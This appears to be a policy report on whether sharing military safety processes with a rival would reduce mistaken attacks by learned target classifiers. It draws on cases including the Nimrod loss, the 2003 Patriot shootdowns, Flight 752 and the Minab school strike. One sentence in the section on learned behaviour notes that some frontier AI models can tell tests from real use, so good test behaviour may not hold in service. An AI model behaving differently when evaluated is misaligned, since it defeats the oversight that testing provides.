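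This is probably the best evidence that a process can reduce accidents without an accompanying package of technique. But workplace hazards are unusually easy to find. Anyone walking past can see a missing machine guard or a wet floor, and regulators and insurers already publish advice on how to deal with them. That puts most workplaces near the top of the model's table. The Australian review of safety management systems found a similar split between everyday injuries and rare disasters.

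### The chemical industry's code

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program consisted almost entirely of process requirements, and for the first fifteen years the industry did little to check compliance. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the program in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association's roughly 180 member companies had to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

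*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the codes specified which functions to perform and which specialists to employ, but not what results to achieve. Each company set its own targets, and could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check the report. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

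King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. They found no evidence that joining had sped up a company's improvement, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than other companies. They concluded that such a code is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

This is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan attributed in 1977 to the formal structures that outsiders expect an organisation to have. Managers who want approval put their effort into the manual because outsiders can see a manual, a job title or a signed form much more easily than what happens on a night shift. They need not intend to deceive anyone. King and Lenox add that a shared code can also make careless companies harder to identify, because all the companies that adopt it look alike on paper.

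Later research is more mixed. Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to the code. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) tries to correct for this by using the pressure that pollution regulators put on each company. It assumes that this pressure makes a company more likely to join but does not itself change the number of accidents at a plant. Across 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, it finds that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. Such a large effect deserves some caution, because a company under pressure over pollution might also tighten its safety rules.

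The same researchers found the opposite for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a companion paper using similar methods, found more pollution from plants whose owners had joined than from comparable plants whose owners had not.

One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on their research. If this explanation is right, companies used the codes where doing so saved them money and neglected them elsewhere.

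The code also reassured outsiders. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. Some of that confidence was deserved if there were fewer accidents, but the public had no good way of knowing whether there were. A state's announcement that all its drone programmes now keep a hazard log could similarly reassure a neighbouring rival.

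The industry added an outside check in 2005, when Responsible Care began requiring all members to be certified by an independent third party (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes generally have impartial evaluation and an outside threat, either from campaigners or from a government that might regulate. Two rival militaries would find both difficult to arrange.

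### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 was supporting troops over southern Afghanistan. Fire and smoke warnings went off within 90 seconds of the aircraft finishing mid-air refuelling. It exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that had overflowed during refuelling and touched a pipe carrying hot air from the engines. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

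The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why nobody had noticed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traced it to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. It also found that the RAF had a good opportunity to discover the fault shortly before the crash. From 2002, British rules required every military aircraft to have a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

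BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. A Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Together they had most of the processes that a state might share with a rival. The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, and Haddon-Cave's later speeches describe what happened to each process.

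| Process on paper | What people did |
|---|---|
| List every hazard and record its status | BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague note that they needed further work |
| Tell the customer what remains unfinished | BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings that the job was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was open |
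| Have the customer check the work | The project team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully |
| Have an official judge each remaining risk | The project team rated the fire hazard "Tolerable" |
| Obtain an independent opinion | QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports |
| Consult the people who use the equipment | Nobody at the Nimrod's home base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed |

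The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, fire from the hot-air pipe, was in the log as H73, but BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified. Because the log had an owner, a status and a signature for each hazard, this should have been obvious to anyone who read it. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the work was still going on, and that should have been a further warning.

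Haddon-Cave blamed both individuals and organisations. The review criticised ten people: three at BAE Systems, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run military logistics. Nearly everyone had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry had also reorganised repeatedly and told its logistics branch to cut costs by 20% in five years. In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave quoted a former senior officer, who recalled that officers who wanted promotion had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to be on top of their budget.

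The Nimrod case does not show what happens when an organisation lacks technique, because BAE Systems was the successor to the companies that had designed the pipework. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill, care and attention would have uncovered the danger and prevented the loss. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company accepted that it had failed to apply its own procedures and apologised. In the model, a programme with good engineers has a high d, but the Nimrod case suggests that d also depends on whether those engineers believe there is anything to find.

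The danger had existed for decades before the safety case, which did harm by making people stop looking for it. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. He also criticised auditors for examining the process and ignoring the substance. An inquiry into a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had reported the same failing in 2001. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. The ministry's staff could have read that report before they began the third phase of the Nimrod safety case.

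Checking substance takes technical knowledge. The London Review of Books compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher had the required written hazard plan, and health inspectors had looked at it. The plan gave a cooling speed for meat that was physically impossible. An inspector who knows only the process can confirm that the plan has a section on cooling, but only someone who knows how fast meat cools can see that the section is false.

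Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and having the military write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Britain also set up a Military Aviation Authority, whose manual for safety cases, *MASSC*, puts the responsibility on the operator, who understands the system.

One of Haddon-Cave's six principles, that a risk case should be "home-grown", limits what a foreign state can usefully provide. A document translated from the sharing state's manual would clearly not qualify. The sharing state could send headings and questions, but the rival's own pilots and engineers would have to write the answers. Boeing's advisers in China seem to have understood this when they suggested solutions and let Chinese officials reach their own conclusions.

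In the review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave also reminds those in authority that "a safe and airworthy fleet is also a more capable and effective fleet". He meant this as a reason for Britain to follow his recommendations, but it is equally a reason to hesitate before recommending them to an adversary.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Did staff already have the technique? | Did anyone check daily practice? | Outcome |
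|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Yes, but used it inconsistently | Yes, through a data collector at each hospital whom outside researchers had trained | Fewer deaths and complications |
| Ontario | Yes | Mostly the hospitals themselves | Little or no improvement |
| OHSAS 18001 | Probably, since most hazards were familiar | Yes, outside auditors | About a fifth fewer injuries |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes, at least in the large companies | No | Pollution no better, accidents apparently fewer |
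| Nimrod | Yes | No; the reviewers did not read the reports | The known hazard stayed in the aircraft |

Every organisation in the table had the technique or could easily get it, so these cases cannot show that process helps a programme whose engineers don't know how to find its hazards. The poorer hospitals in the 2009 study come closest. They made larger gains than the rich ones, but they had trained surgeons and antibiotics. For a programme without the equivalent, there is only the model, which predicts a small benefit that a modest increase in flying could cancel.

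Where the technique was present, the clearest difference between cases is whether competent outsiders helped to check what people were actually doing. It probably also matters whether the people doing the work take part. In the eight hospitals, local staff adapted the checklist to their own routines, while the Nimrod's crews never saw their safety case. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially as organisations that care about safety tend to meet several at once.

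A sharing state can write an inspection requirement into the process it offers. It cannot supply the inspectors without also supplying technique, and it could not find out whether the rival's inspectors had read the log. It might ask for figures that are harder to produce by ticking boxes, such as how many hazards have stayed open for more than six months, but Ontario's 98% shows that a self-reported figure may mean little.

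Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that the rival would also use a shared process selectively. Commanders have more reason to prevent crashes on their own runways than to prevent mistaken attacks on foreign trucks. Unless the foreign government imposes serious consequences for such attacks, the process will probably reduce runway crashes sooner than mistaken attacks, although preventing those attacks is the main reason for sharing it.

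## What the process needs when the system has learned its behaviour

To prevent mistaken attacks, a military first has to find out when its drones are likely to make them. With a learned target classifier, that takes more technique than spotting a missing machine guard or an overdue signature. In a conventional program, engineers write instructions for each situation, and a reviewer can compare them with the specification. For a classifier, engineers instead supply labelled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it reproduces most of the labels. If the images include no pickup truck with a covered load at dusk, a reviewer cannot tell from the code what the classifier will do with one.

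Learned behaviour is also harder to repair. A programmer who corrects a line of ordinary code can usually work out which functions depend on it. Retraining a classifier on dusk images also changes parameters it uses at noon, so the programme has to test it at noon again. Any new fault reaches every drone that receives the update. Some frontier AI models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in service.

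### Failure rates that depend on the surroundings

In civil aviation, hardware must meet a numerical target, such as no more than one failure in 1,000 flight hours. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Like MIL-STD-882E, these guidelines instead require more rigorous work where a failure would do more harm, so software safety in aviation has depended largely on process. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to demand both a rigorous process and a numerical target for learned components. Engineers would have to translate that target into measures of the model's performance.

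Such a target is hard to check because a learned model does not wear out like a generator. Once training has finished, it gives the same answer to the same input every time. Pai therefore defines its probability of failure by the inputs it meets:

P(failure) = the sum of Pr(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

Here Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x. Suppose the patrol drone's classifier mislabels every truck it sees in low sun and no others. If 2% of trucks appear in low sun, its failure rate is 2%. If commanders move the patrols to dawn and that share rises to 40%, so does the failure rate, even though the software hasn't changed. An enemy who knows the weakness can raise the rate further by moving its trucks when the sun is low.

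Pai's worked example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component a 0.0002 probability of missing the sign. The component checks twelve images and confirms a detection only if it finds the sign in enough of them. Pai's method works back from the overall target to an acceptable miss rate for a single image.

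The answer depends heavily on how errors cluster. Suppose the component needs six detections out of twelve. If errors in the twelve images were independent, it could miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target, because seven or more misses would be very rare. But twelve images of one sign in the same glare are nearly identical. If glare spoils either all twelve or none, the component misses 12% of signs, 600 times the target. An engineer needs test data to tell which case is closer to the truth, and a rule that someone must sign for the result does not supply those data.

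### Hazard analysis by people who do not know the technology

STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands, requires knowledge of machine learning only at a fairly late stage. An analyst without that knowledge can list the losses, draw the control structure and write down that the classifier might label a civilian truck "military". Working out how that could happen takes someone who knows how classifiers fail. That person can think of possible causes, such as too few training images taken at dusk, a dirty lens or a deliberate disguise, and judge which are likely.

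Recent guidance helps analysts ask questions more than it helps them find answers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts each step of STPA to machine learning and extends it to harms less severe than death or major damage. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to support the work. Language models might ease a shortage of analysts, but someone would still need to be able to recognise their bad suggestions.

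STPA can sometimes lead to a remedy that works whatever caused the error. If the drone cannot fire until radar confirms the camera's label, the programme doesn't need to know why the camera was wrong. It still has to test whether the two sensors fail in the same conditions.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows how much of this work a written process can cover. It sets out six stages for building a safety case for a learned component. Two scientists from the British defence ministry's research laboratory were among those who commented on the draft. The guidance is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, so it suits a target classifier.

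| Stage | What process supplies | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | An instruction to state what the component must do to keep the whole system safe, allowing for operators and backup sensors | A hazard analysis of the system and a level of acceptable risk |
| 2. Safety requirements | A duty to set requirements for performance and robustness, and to validate them | Metrics, and knowledge of which errors cause harm |
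| 3. Data | Four headings (relevance, completeness, accuracy, balance), three separate datasets and a log of decisions | The images, people able to label them, and simulators for scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film |
| 4. Model learning | A record that justifies each choice, and a test on data kept out of training | Skill in choosing and training models |
| 5. Verification | At least one check of every requirement, by people sufficiently independent of the developers | Images chosen to make the model fail, tools that add blur or rain, and methods of mathematical proof |
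| 6. Deployment | Monitoring of assumptions, a log of erroneous outputs, and a repeat of the stage for every update | Monitoring software, realistic scenarios, and a test range or a validated simulator |

A developer who completes all six stages of AMLAS has 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians. Six are blank argument templates, which the University of York has published. The other 28 concern the developer's own system and include the model, three datasets, four logs and several sets of test results. A rival can already read the instructions for producing these, so a state that recommended AMLAS would give away almost nothing, and the rival would still have to do most of the work.

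Requirements that include numbers clearly take technique to write. For a self-driving car, a demand to identify pedestrians near a crossing might become one to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. A single accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70. If the patrol drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured carrier, it may kill a farmer, whereas the opposite mistake loses it a target.

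The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions a system must handle. The York guidance uses the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. There are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and the data might contain no 40 mph sign that is half hidden in light rain early in the morning. According to the guidance, most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and developers should explain why the gaps are tolerable. A programme office could adopt that rule quickly, but filling the gaps might take years of test flights. The completed list of gaps would be a finding of great value to an enemy.

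Process is still useful when the system has learned its behaviour. AMLAS tells developers to hide the verification images from the team that builds the model, because the team could otherwise fix the model's failures on those images without fixing the general weakness behind them. Any military could copy this rule. How people settle disagreements over labels can also matter. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists adjudicated their disagreements than when the same three took a majority vote. A rival that adopted this procedure for images of vehicles would probably attack fewer civilian trucks, and it would also find more of the military ones.

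The sharing state could fill some of the remaining gaps by sending test images, but those images might reveal where its own classifiers fail. The rival could also train on them. Scores on many AI safety tests rise with general capability, so a drone that passed would probably be a better weapon.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

A good argument against giving technique so much weight is that accidents with automated weapons often have ordinary causes, such as a missed check or an unanswered call, which knowledge of machine learning would not prevent. Three military cases support this to varying degrees, although none is known to have begun with a learned classifier misreading an image. In the tables that follow, "yes" means that a written rule, if followed, would probably have exposed the problem. "Partly" means that a rule could have raised the question, but answering it or fixing the problem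 needed technique, equipment or intelligence. These judgements are made with hindsight.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into one of the losses. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait on March 22, the battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

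| Contributing factor in the British inquiry | Could a shared process have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | Yes, through a check with controllers after take-off, which the reviewing commander later recommended |
| The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes | Yes, through a checklist before it went on duty |
| The battery was operating alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Yes, through a rule that a senior officer must accept the risk, though the officer might have done so |
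| Return routes took no account of where the Patriots were | Yes, through a joint review of the airspace plan |
| Instructions for flying without a transponder were misleading | Yes, through independent review |
| The classification criteria covered anti-radar missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq | Partly; narrowing them required intelligence and testing |
| The rules of engagement did not adequately protect friendly aircraft | Partly; a reviewer would have had to know how the system could misclassify them |
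| Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Partly; someone had to design realistic drills |

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Following the procedures did not prevent the shootdown because they were poor.

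At least one of the problems was well known. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the coalition's encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never had enough support to be fixed properly. A hazard log with a named owner and a senior signature would have made the problem harder to neglect, although engineers would still have had to fix it.

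By the Defense Science Board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every report would be wrong almost a third of the time. Anyone could have asked how many friendly aircraft the system would see for each enemy weapon, and a standard that requires this estimate contains no secrets. The board recommended giving operators more control, but this meant changing the software and displays as well as the training.

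### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

In January 2020, a misaligned Iranian air defence unit shot down Flight 752, a Ukrainian airliner. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, and it expected a counterstrike. The misalignment, which Iran's investigators first put at 107 degrees and later at 105, made the airliner appear to be coming from the direction of Iraq. In *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the Government of Canada accepted that a misalignment was likely but put most of the blame on decisions made above the operator's level.

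| Contributing factor in the Iranian or Canadian report | Could a shared process have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Authorities left the airspace open and did not warn airlines that missile units were on high alert beside the airport | Yes, through a rule on who must close it and when, unless senior officials overrode the rule |
| Nobody realigned the unit after it moved | Yes, through a second person's check after every move |
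| The operator reported a threat and received no reply from command | Partly; a rule could say what to do in silence, but the unit also needed a working link |
| Command did not notice the misalignment | Partly; it needed a way to compare the unit's radar picture with its own |
| Civil flight data may not have reached the unit | Partly; a rule could require it, but someone had to build the connection |
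| The operator fired without approval | No; Iran already required approval |

Four airliners left the airport between 04:54, when the unit moved, and 05:39, according to FlightGlobal. If the unit was tracking them, they should also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The Canadian team concluded that the unit's commanders should have spotted such a large error, and that the shooting would not have happened if command had worked properly. Only Iran has full access to the witnesses and evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which of these failures mattered most.

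The Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity* quotes Iran's final report, which attributes the failure of its safeguards to an "unanticipated" error in identifying threats. But a missile unit on high alert next to an international airport might obviously mistake an airliner for an attacker. That risk belongs near the top of any hazard list, and people could put it there without understanding the radar. Still, a list can only achieve so much, since the operator fired without the required approval. Sharing that rule again would have added nothing. A lock that prevented a launch without a code from command might have worked, but sharing it would have meant sharing a technique rather than a process.

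### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, and in July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on November 26. There is therefore no official list of causes, so the table relies on what officials told the American press.

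Most of these details appear in CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of American reports. The information about staffing cuts comes from Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation.

| Contributing factor in press reports | Could a shared process have caught it? |
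|---|---|
| Officials had classed the site as military years earlier, although satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch | Yes, through an expiry date on target information |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019, in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database | Yes, through a rule that every such note must reach the owner of the target file |
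| Some staff expected the Maven targeting platform to flag outdated information, but its supplier, Palantir, says this was not its responsibility | Yes, through a written decision on who checks |
| Some staff relied too heavily on Maven | Partly; they needed tests to show when its output deserved trust |
| The office for protecting civilians had lost staff | No; a process can require an office but cannot fund it |

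AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, while David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision, and both could be true. CCTV's report quotes Palantir as saying that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If the press accounts are right, a better image classifier at the moment of attack might have made no difference, because the information that could have saved the school had been in an American computer for seven years.

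### How far the three cases support process

By these markings, a shared process could probably have caught ten of the 19 factors and helped with another seven. That is a strong reason not to dismiss process just because a weapon contains software few people understand. In the transponder problem and the change of use at Minab, somebody had noticed the hazard and the organisation failed to act, so both fit the detection-and-action model well.

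However, the count probably overstates how much process helps. It is much easier to write the rule that would have prevented an accident after it happens than to pick that rule beforehand from hundreds of others. Two of the three cases also involved the United States, which had issued its first system safety standard 34 years before the Patriot losses. A Chinese officer could fairly ask why American procedures should work better in China than they did in Kuwait or at Central Command.

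The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado used explicit criteria to identify missiles. The British board of inquiry could examine those criteria, see that they covered far more than Iraq's missiles, and say that they should have been narrower. If a learned classifier had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, the board would have had no list of criteria to read. To work out what had gone wrong, it would have needed the training data, a collection of similar radar tracks, and people who could test the model on them. A rival with the same rules for setting up a board, but without those people, might conclude only that the classifier had made an error.

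## What the rival already has and whether it uses it

China already has written versions of many of the processes a sharing state could offer. Several of its national military standards (GJB) on safety and quality follow American or international models. China's 1984 rules on military standardisation required officials to study advanced foreign standards and adopt them where they suit Chinese conditions. An offer from Washington would therefore help only where Chinese standards have a gap or Chinese engineers don't follow them.

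### Chinese standards and their foreign models

GJB 900, first issued in 1990, is China's counterpart to the American system safety standard, MIL-STD-882. *Research on Functional Hazard Assessment Technology of Military Aircraft* (Li and An, 2020) quotes the current version's goal, which is to identify, eliminate or reduce risks through planned management, design, analysis and verification. Like MIL-STD-882, GJB 900 grades hazards by severity. A related Chinese standard for space products, which Code of China offers in English, lists work items that each programme selects and adapts, much like the optional tasks in MIL-STD-882. Chinese drafters could easily have obtained the American text. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an earlier revision of MIL-STD-882, carries a notice allowing unlimited distribution, and Sweden's defence procurement agency has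 a copy on its website.

The Chinese standard for reporting failures, GJB 841, derives from a system that the American defence industry developed in the 1950s, according to Luo, Yang and Xu (2024) in *Comparative Analysis of Failure Management Standard GJB 841 and Regulation CCAR21.5*. A contractor records what failed, who saw it, how long the item had been running and under what conditions. Engineers then confirm the fault, find its cause, and test and apply a remedy.

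For software, China has GJB 5000, which resembles Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), an American model that rates how well an organisation manages its software work. Both have five levels and include practices for analysing the causes of problems. The Pentagon paid for the Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2002), which anyone could distribute. New versions reach Chinese readers quickly. A consultancy's blog post, *CMMI 3.0的276条实践中英文对照* (2023), gave all 276 practices of CMMI 3.0 in Chinese about three months after the release.

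China's GJB 9001 adds military requirements to the ISO 9001 quality standard. The introduction to its 2009 edition, *Quality management systems requirements*, from the General Armament Department of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has the same four headings as the introduction to the 2008 edition of ISO 9001. *浅析GJB9001标准的发展历程及展望*, a short history of GJB 9001, describes how the standard moved from separate elements to linked processes and later from preventive measures to risk management. The same changes appeared in ISO 9001 in 2000 and 2015.

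China has also gained some techniques from published Western standards. *A comparative study of GJB 150A and GJB 150 (Part I)* says that China's most widely used military test standard, which covers how equipment withstands its environment, is fully equivalent to the relevant parts of the American MIL-STD-810F. According to *Comparative Analysis and Research on the Airborne Software Standard of GJB 5000B*, China's military airborne software must now meet both GJB 5000 and DO-178C, a Western civil aviation standard.

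| Chinese standard | Subject | Foreign counterpart | How close they are | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJB 900 | System safety | MIL-STD-882 | Similar aims and severity grades | Process |
| GJB 841 | Reporting and correcting failures | American failure-reporting systems | Derived from American practice | Process |
| GJB 5000 | Managing software development | CMMI | Five levels in each, with some matching practices | Process |
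| GJB 9001 | Quality management | ISO 9001 | Same framework, with military additions | Process |
| GJB 150A | Environmental testing | MIL-STD-810F | Equivalent in the relevant parts | Technique |

China has also developed its own processes. After the rocket failures of the 1990s, its space industry adopted a method called "zeroing" (*guiling*) for resolving quality problems. Engineers must locate the fault, explain how it happened, reproduce it, prove that the remedy works and check other products for the same weakness. These steps cover much of what the 1996 review committee was asking for when it questioned the unexplained signal from the Long March guidance platform. The International Organization for Standardization published a version in 2015, so other countries could adopt the method from China. *Reason Analysis and Problem Zeroing Practice of GJB 5000B* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2024) applies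 it to military software. Yang works in a PLA office that supervises contractors.

It is therefore hard to argue that giving China a general safety standard would reveal anything or do much good. A Chinese programme office that ignores GJB 900 has no obvious reason to follow the American original.

### Where practice departs from the text

Engineers may not understand a standard that their country has copied. A user of the Chinese programming site CSDN wrote a study note on GJB 438B, a standard for military software documents, and could not make sense of a chapter heading that, read literally, seemed to mean "analyse suggestion system". The user found an American template with the same structure, in which the heading was "Analysis of the proposed system". The Chinese version had also left out the American text's explanation that the distinction between a system's states and its modes is arbitrary.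 An engineer who didn't look up the original might have spent time trying to get the distinction right.

Chinese quality managers call the gap between a documented system and daily work *liang zhang pi*, or "two skins". It is the same problem as decoupling in the American chemical industry. Outsiders can't easily judge how common it is in Chinese weapons programmes, because inspectors do not publish their findings, but technical papers give some hints. In 2020, when China had had a system safety standard for 30 years, Li and An, who work for an aircraft manufacturer in Xi'an, complained that traditional safety analysis lacked a systematic way to work down from the whole aircraft to its hardware and software. They borrowed a method from civil aviation to do this and applied it to an aircraft with 15 main functions and 71 subsidiary ones.

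Their worked example also shows why someone has to read a completed form. They rate the loss of all wheel brakes on landing at level II, which on their scale requires serious injury, serious damage or a great increase in the crew's workload. Yet they predict only minor injuries and slight damage, which would normally be level III. They may have been thinking of the workload, since the pilot would have to dump fuel, drop bombs and release a parachute, but a reviewer would need to ask.

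Other authors have proposed changes to how organisations apply the standards. In *Research and practice of management methods to enhance military software development capability*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) recommend making one person responsible for the software on each project, as a better way to solve development problems. This suggests that responsibility was not already clear.

Enforcement is weaker in the Chinese military than in Chinese civil aviation, whose rules could give the military a better model of failure reporting. Luo and colleagues point out that GJB 841 has no legal force of its own, so organisations follow it only if a contract requires it or their managers choose to. The corresponding aviation rule is compulsory. A company that designs civil aircraft or parts must tell the regulator within 48 hours of judging that an event has made them unsafe, and the regulator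 can order changes.

### What Chinese authors write about testing AI

Chinese authors have described a gap in the standards most clearly for AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers thought that China was behind the United States, and many doubted that AI was reliable enough for war. They worried about systems that nobody could explain or control, and about attacks on civilians or friendly forces. Some warned that unreliable weapons could start a war between great powers.

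The authors complained that testing was expensive and lacked standards. They also noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that the tests can be dangerous. China also has little combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed on paper and was seldom digitised.

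The table sorts several of the authors' requests by whether American process documents could meet them.

| What Chinese authors asked for | Type | Could process documents supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing intelligent weapons | Process and technique | Partly; Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 model practices cover roles and stages but few methods |
| Tests by every supplier before anyone connects the parts | Process | Yes |
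| Better tracking of military data | Process and technique | Partly; a rule can require records, but somebody has to build the databases |
| Standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles | Technique | No |
| Simulation methods for algorithms and weapons | Technique | No |
| Dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment | Equipment | No |

Most of these requests are for things a state would be unwise to give a rival. For example, a standard dataset for testing missiles would improve the rival's missiles.

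The articles are useful evidence of what some Chinese specialists think, but not of what the PLA does. Many of the authors were outside the PLA, and those inside might not have known about its latest work or had permission to discuss it. Criticising the PLA can also damage a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations as indirect criticism. If an author recommended a test standard, Bresnick took this as a sign that China needed one. This is a reasonable way to study a closed system, but some of the recommendations may have been ordinary suggestions rather than admissions of weakness.

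The articles are also four to six years old. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on thousands of requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA sought AI for command, surveillance and targeting, so it has not waited for its specialists' doubts to be resolved. Some of those doubts remain, and *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), still reports bottlenecks in adapting such software to the battlefield.

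Bresnick told Lawfare that many people in the United States expect China to cut corners on testing because it feels it has to catch up. The journal articles show that Chinese specialists know the risks, so if China does cut corners, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason, and lecturing it on why testing matters would achieve little.

### What is known about Russia

Public evidence about Russia is much more limited. Like China, Russia has a general process on paper. Its defence industry has a military quality standard, GOST RV 0015-002, that builds on ISO 9001, and the defence ministry stations representatives in factories to accept or reject equipment.

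After one trial, a Russian institution found faults and admitted them. In 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute described how the Uran-9, a remote-controlled armed vehicle, had performed in Syria. Operators had repeatedly lost contact with it, in the worst cases for up to an hour and a half, and its sensors and gun had also had problems. The institute concluded that such vehicles would not be ready for ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years. The army reportedly took the Uran-9 into service within about a year, after its makers said they had fixed the faults. Outsiders cannot tell whether the repairs worked or the army adopted the vehicle despite its faults.

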